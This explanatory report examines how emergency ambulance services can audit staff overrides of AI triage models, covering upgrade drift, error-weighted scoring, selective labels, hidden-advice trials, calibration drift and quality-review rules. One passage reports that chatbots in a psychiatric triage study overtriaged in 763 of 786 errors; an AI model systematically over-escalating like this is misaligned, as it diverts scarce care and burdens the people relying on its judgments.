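The managers should agree in advance when these changes begin, for example when 20 patients have waited more than half an hour. East of England Ambulance Service's *Clinical Safety Plan Update* sets out three levels of pressure above normal, each with its own actions. Under the most severe pressure, a service may not send an ambulance to some patients. SECAmb's *EOC Clinical Safety Plan (CSP) No Send Audit Procedure* (2025) requires staff to look for these calls afterwards and score the risk to the patients.

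### Do easy upgrades push every priority upward?

If one person can raise a priority with a click but lowering it requires a second person, priorities will tend to rise. Suppose a centre gives 30% of calls high priority, and each month 1% of the calls still rated low move up permanently. After three years, 51% of calls will have high priority. High-priority patients will then wait longer, which gives staff a reason to upgrade more calls.

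An AI system can add to the problem. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 763 of the chatbots' 786 errors were overtriage and 23 were undertriage. A model trained on the final priorities will also treat past upgrades as correct, even those staff made only because the patient had waited too long.

This is a serious objection to making upgrades easier than downgrades, but a strict limit on upgrades would be worse, because it could block an upgrade for the next patient in real danger. A service can instead set an expected range for the share of calls given high priority. If the share exceeds that range, managers should look for the codes, staff habits or model settings responsible. They also need to keep the original priority on record. English services may continue to report an upgraded incident in its original category, which keeps it from being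 mixed in with incidents that started in the higher one.

The service should train the model on what happened to patients rather than on the priorities staff gave them, and adjust its threshold when overtriage grows. In the psychiatric test, recalibration improved the chatbots' accuracy without making them miss more emergencies. Upgrades made during a surge should expire when it ends, so that a temporary exception doesn't become the normal response to that kind of call. Downgrades need to be quick, because a call-taker has less reason to leave a doubtful call at high priority if a clinician usually answers a downgrade request within two minutes.

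## How can a service tell whether its overrides help?

Letting staff overrule a system makes sense only if they are right often enough when they disagree with it, and the override rate doesn't measure that. If staff override 2% of recommendations, the system may be very good, or staff may be accepting whatever appears on the screen or changing their answers until the software gives the recommendation they want. A high rate is just as ambiguous. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that hospital staff can override more than 90% of some medication alerts. Most of those overrides may be right, but the few that are wrong are dangerous.

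A compliance target has the same defect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Staff who accept all of an accurate system's advice will get good results without that ability.

### Who was right when they disagreed?

When staff and the system agree, the power to override doesn't change the patient's priority, so a service can look only at the disagreements. It needs to know how many of the patients staff upgraded were urgent, and how many of those they downgraded were, and to weight each error by how serious it is.

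Suppose a service records 200 overrides in a month and considers an undertriage 30 times as bad as an overtriage.

| | Staff raised the priority | Staff lowered the priority |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 120 | 80 |
| Urgent patients | 12 | 4 |
| Non-urgent patients | 108 | 76 |
| Errors avoided | 12 undertriages | 76 overtriages |
| Errors caused | 108 overtriages | 4 undertriages |
| Net gain, in overtriages | 12 × 30 − 108 = 252 | 76 − 4 × 30 = −44 |

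Only 10% of the staff's upgrades were right, but the upgrades helped overall. Their downgrades did harm overall, even though 95% of them were right. A manager who combined the results of all 200 overrides would see a net gain of 208 and might never look at the downgrades.

The result depends on how much worse an undertriage is than an overtriage. The upgrades are worthwhile if it is more than 9 times as bad (108/12), and the downgrades are worthwhile if it is less than 19 times as bad (76/4). Managers who can't agree on a ratio of 30 can use these thresholds to check whether their disagreement affects the result. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a study of bail decisions, presents its results this way, marking the combinations of error weights at which the judge did better than the algorithm.

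The service also needs to allow for chance. At a ratio of 30, the break-even point is one urgent patient in 31, or 3.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the share of urgent patients is about 5% to 17% among the upgrades, which is clearly above that point. Among the downgrades it is about 1% to 12%, which includes the break-even point, so the downgrades may have done no net harm. The service should check the downgrades more closely, but it would need several more months of data before concluding that staff are bad at them.

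An override log also leaves out cases in which staff first disagreed with the AI but then accepted its answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) includes these by taking all cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's and calculating how often people accepted the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. For experiments that recorded no first answer, the researchers estimated the same rates by comparing people who saw the advice with people who didn't. A dispatch centre could ask staff for a first answer in a sample of queue decisions, though not during a suspected cardiac arrest.

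### Outcomes that nobody sees

The 4 urgent patients in the example are easier to count than the 12. Downgraded patients waited, so their outcomes are evidence of whether waiting was safe. As in Oslo, nobody knows what would have happened to the upgraded patients if they had waited.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that it arises when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are available. In 1983, Begg and Greenes described a closely related problem in medicine, verification bias. If only some patients get the definitive test, a study of those patients can misjudge how accurate the diagnosis was.

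To judge upgrades, a service needs evidence that is unlikely to be affected by faster help, such as an expert's opinion of the recorded call. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* relied on what crews found at the scene, because time and treatment on the way to hospital can change what the hospital finds.

There are no crew findings for callers who never got an ambulance. To find out what happened to such callers, Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage*, linked 999 calls in Yorkshire to national hospital and death records. They followed 12,653 adults with suspected COVID-19 who called between April and June 2020. About 2,000 got no ambulance after their first call. Of these, 70 (3.5%) died or needed organ support within 30 days, and a study that used only crews' reports on those first calls would have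 missed them all.

Linked records still have gaps. Marincowitz and colleagues could include only callers whom the national health data service had traced, and they had to use severe outcomes, so someone who survived a stroke at home without organ support would count as correctly triaged. About a third of the 70 died or needed organ support within three days. Some of the others may have been fairly well when they called.

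The measure used to judge overrides should also differ from the outcome the model learned to predict, as NEWS partly did in the Swedish ranking trial. If both are hospital admission, a correct upgrade for a severe allergic reaction may count as an error if the patient is not admitted.

A measure with only two levels, urgent and below urgent, can miss useful overrides. Among the breathless Dutch callers, the nurses' overrides barely changed the number of seriously ill people rated below urgent, which was 140 instead of 135. But the percentages published by Spek and colleagues imply that the number of seriously ill callers assigned only telephone advice fell from about 22 to 13, while the number due to be seen within three hours rose from about 96 to 112. Scoring each level separately would give the nurses some credit for that change.

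### Listening to the calls again

A reviewer who knows that the patient died will hear warnings that nobody could fairly have been expected to notice. In *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, the 14 junior researchers who listened to the recordings did not know the diagnoses, and two colleagues checked a third of the calls. A service could go further and show reviewers the system's and the staff member's priorities unlabelled and in random order.

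Blind review takes a lot of listening, and it doesn't supply missing outcomes. The Dutch researchers could not obtain a final diagnosis for 25% of the calls they had listened to, though those patients resembled the rest. Reviewers may also disagree. In *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander’s emotional stress state*, five trained evaluators rated how distressed callers sounded on a five-level scale, but their ratings varied too much, so the researchers switched to a simpler scale. A service should have two people review some of the same calls before it relies on either person's judgment of whether a patient sounded ill.

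Recordings are also the best way to find workarounds. A reviewer writes down what the caller said, compares it with the answers entered in the software, and runs the protocol again on the caller's own words. If that gives a different priority in 18 of 300 randomly chosen calls, staff are changing the result in about 6% of calls, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 9%. Some of these changes will be typing mistakes, but the service can add the deliberate ones to the table of overrides and score them in the same way. Reviewers could use a log of every edited answer to decide where to look, but they would not find cases where a nurse entered the convenient answer the first time.

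### Running the model silently, or hiding its advice

Before launch, a service can run the model on live calls with its output hidden from staff. The service can then measure how often the model's output differs from staff decisions, without affecting outcomes. But this test doesn't show what staff will do with the advice. In Copenhagen, for example, it could not have revealed how little difference the alerts would make.

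Once staff use the model, the service can hide the model's advice in a random share of cases, as both dispatch trials did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that this also avoids part of the selective labels problem. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 callers.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Callers given low priority | 600 | 650 |
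| Urgent callers among them | 12 | 10 |
| Non-urgent callers among them | 588 | 640 |

Nobody knows how many of the callers given high priority could have waited. But because the service assigned callers at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who could have waited. Staff who saw the advice gave low priority to 52 more of these people, so they must have overtriaged 52 fewer. They also undertriaged 2 fewer callers. If one undertriage counts as much as 30 overtriages, the advice gained 52 + 2 × 30 = 112 units, apart from the effect of chance.

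The calculation assumes that advice affects patients only through the priority that staff choose. This assumption would not quite hold for the Swedish ranking, which also halved the time dispatchers took.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 bail hearings in Wisconsin, where the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen half. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not reduce errors. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, largely because it recommended cash bail for people who did not need it. Greater compliance would therefore have done harm in Wisconsin, though it would probably have helped in the Swedish trial.

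A group without AI advice is also useful for retraining the model. If a model flags breathless callers and early treatment saves them, a new model trained on their outcomes may underestimate the danger of breathlessness. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes training on a "holdout set" of patients whose care the current model did not guide. A larger set makes the next model more accurate but leaves more patients without the current one.

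Hiding the AI's advice is ethically difficult in emergency care. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) makes a case for hiding a score without consent when the outcome won't cause immediate serious harm and patients are not in a compromised position. Many emergency callers meet neither condition. The Swedish trial by Spangler and colleagues covered only non-emergency patients, and an ethics board let the researchers inform them by post afterwards. The researchers lost 250 of 1,495 decisions because at least one patient in each then declined to take part. Hiding advice for whole shifts or centres instead of individual callers would at least treat everyone in the same queue alike.

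### No missed arrests, but out of how many?

Suppose reviewers follow up all 80 downgrades and find no missed cardiac arrests. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n after no events in n cases, a result known as the "rule of three".

| Downgrades with no missed arrest | The true rate could be as high as |
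|---|---|
| 80 | 3.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At 80 downgrades a month, a service would need just over three years to reach 3,000, and the model and half the staff might have changed by then. The same problem gave the London study its very wide intervals for cardiac arrest. Small audits can miss even fairly common harm. An audit of only 50 of the 2,000 Yorkshire callers without an ambulance would have had about a one in six chance of finding no deaths or organ support.

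The number of cases a service needs depends on how harmful the error is. If missing an urgent patient of any kind is 30 times as bad as an overtriage, the break-even point is 3.2%, and about 93 downgrades with no urgent patients among them would be enough. If a missed arrest is 1,000 times as bad as an overtriage, the break-even point is 0.1%, and the service needs all 3,000. It can reach that number sooner by pooling cases with other services that use the same software and rules. It can also count a more common warning sign, such as a NEWS of 7 or more when the crew reaches a downgraded patient.

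### When the model or the callers change

A model's performance can decline even when nobody changes the model. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The table shows the results for one system, which predicted which inpatients would need intensive care within a day. Concordance measures how well the system ranked patients by risk. The calibration slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly, and below 1 when the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low.

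| | Before launch | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The model's ranking of callers had hardly changed after six months, but its risk estimates were already less reliable. A service that uses the model only to order a queue could have tolerated this for a while, but one that upgrades every caller with an estimated risk above 10% could not, because it would upgrade the wrong callers.

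Missing inputs and late data tended to appear before or alongside the loss of calibration. A service can see these problems at once, whereas outcomes took one to three days to arrive for this system and up to eight weeks for another. The study can't prove that the missing data caused the decline, but monitoring for these problems takes little effort. A dispatch centre could track the share of calls with blank fields or failed transcripts, and the share the model never processed, which was a quarter in Copenhagen.

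The service still needs outcome data, and small excesses are easier to detect when added up over time. Suppose a model predicts 20 urgent patients a month among low-priority callers, and the service finds 26, 27, 25 and 28 over four months. Any one of these excesses could be chance, but a total of 106 against an expected 80 is much less likely to be. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of the excesses and signals when it passes a set limit.

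*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) adapts the CUSUM chart for models whose predictions change treatment. The adapted chart follows only patients who received no extra treatment and compares those with the same predicted risk. It works if recorded information accounts for who got treatment, or if any bias in choosing whom to treat stays constant. The second condition could fail in a dispatch centre if staff get better at hearing who is ill. The callers they leave at low priority would then be healthier on average, and an unchanged model would seem to overestimate risk.

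Averages can also hide a group for whom triage works badly. Among the Yorkshire callers who died or needed organ support, the odds of having been sent no ambulance were 1.89 times as high for women as for men (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.26). Marincowitz and colleagues could not run the same check for ethnicity because it was missing from too many records. A service should therefore record the groups it wants to compare, and split its table of overrides by group as well as by direction.

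Spangler and colleagues tested whether a patient's age, sex or complaint still helped to predict NEWS after accounting for the model's score. Age and sex did not, but two of the 41 complaint categories, fever and breathing difficulty, did. About two of 41 categories would reach the usual 5% significance level by chance, but a link between these two and NEWS is plausible.

Equal accuracy may not be the right goal for every group. Spek and colleagues point out that missing a life-threatening illness matters even more in younger people, who are more likely to do well in the long term if it is caught early. A service that agrees could set a lower threshold for them.

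### What services check now

Dispatch centres already review calls, but mostly to check compliance with the protocol. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Quality Assurance (QA)/Quality Improvement (QI)* rule requires centres to review at least 2% of calls in which the dispatcher gave, or should have given, medical instructions, and to include every shift. In California, Monterey County EMS Agency's *Monterey County EMS System Policy 6030* requires a review of every choking, CPR and childbirth call, plus 100 other calls or 3% of them, whichever is more. Austin-Travis County EMS in Texas draws a random sample every day and grades each call from "High Compliance" to "Non-Compliant". Under its *NASCC033 Ambulance Control Quality Assurance System Policy*, Ireland's National Ambulance Service audits an agreed percentage of each day's 999 calls.

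These reviews can find a skipped question, but they aren't designed to show whether an override helped. A random 2% sample of the 200 overrides in the example would contain 4 calls and have about an 8% chance of including at least one of the 4 harmful downgrades. Reviewing all 80 downgrades at ten minutes each would take about 13 hours a month, which many services could manage.

Software may take over some of the work of listening to calls. *LogiDebrief* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to check emergency calls against the protocol, partly because human reviewers can't keep up. New York's fire department handled up to 6,500 emergency calls a day at peak times in 2024, so reviewing even 2% of them on such a day would mean listening to 130 calls. A similar system could compare every transcript with the answers staff entered and send the mismatches to a person. A revised US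 standard for quality review in emergency call centres includes guidance on AI, according to APCO International's *APCO Announces the Final Approval and Publication of Quality Assurance* (2025).

Hospitals are not far ahead of dispatch services in monitoring their AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019, increased its focus on monitoring only recently. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has cleared. Dispatch services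 would similarly do well to ring back a random sample of callers whom both the protocol and the model rated low, since no disagreement would bring those calls to a reviewer's attention.

### Changing the threshold, the protocol or the training

The pattern of errors suggests what to change.

| What the service finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| Callers just below the threshold are urgent more often than the threshold allows | Recalibrate the model, or lower the threshold if the estimates are right but managers set it too high |
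| Correct upgrades keep citing the same fact | Add a question to the protocol, or an input to the model |
| Staff keep changing the same answer | Rewrite the question or the rule behind it |
| Some staff downgrade well and others badly | Train the second group, or limit who may downgrade |
| Staff reject good advice as often as bad | Show them how their past overrides turned out |

Differences between staff can also reveal what the model lacks. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than an algorithm's recommendations. Extra details from the case files helped researchers predict the better judges' decisions but not the weaker judges', which suggests that the better judges were using the details that mattered. A dispatch centre could ask the staff whose overrides turn out best what they listen for. It would first need enough overrides from each person,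 since someone who makes two downgrades a month could look excellent or terrible by luck.

Suppose all 4 urgent patients among the 80 downgrades were breathless, and staff downgraded 20 breathless callers in total. Banning downgrades for breathlessness would leave 60 correct downgrades and turn the loss of 44 into a gain of 60. But the managers would have chosen the rule after seeing those 4 cases, so it would be bound to look good on this data. They should test it on the next few months' downgrades and have reviewers keep scoring the breathless callers whom staff would have downgraded.
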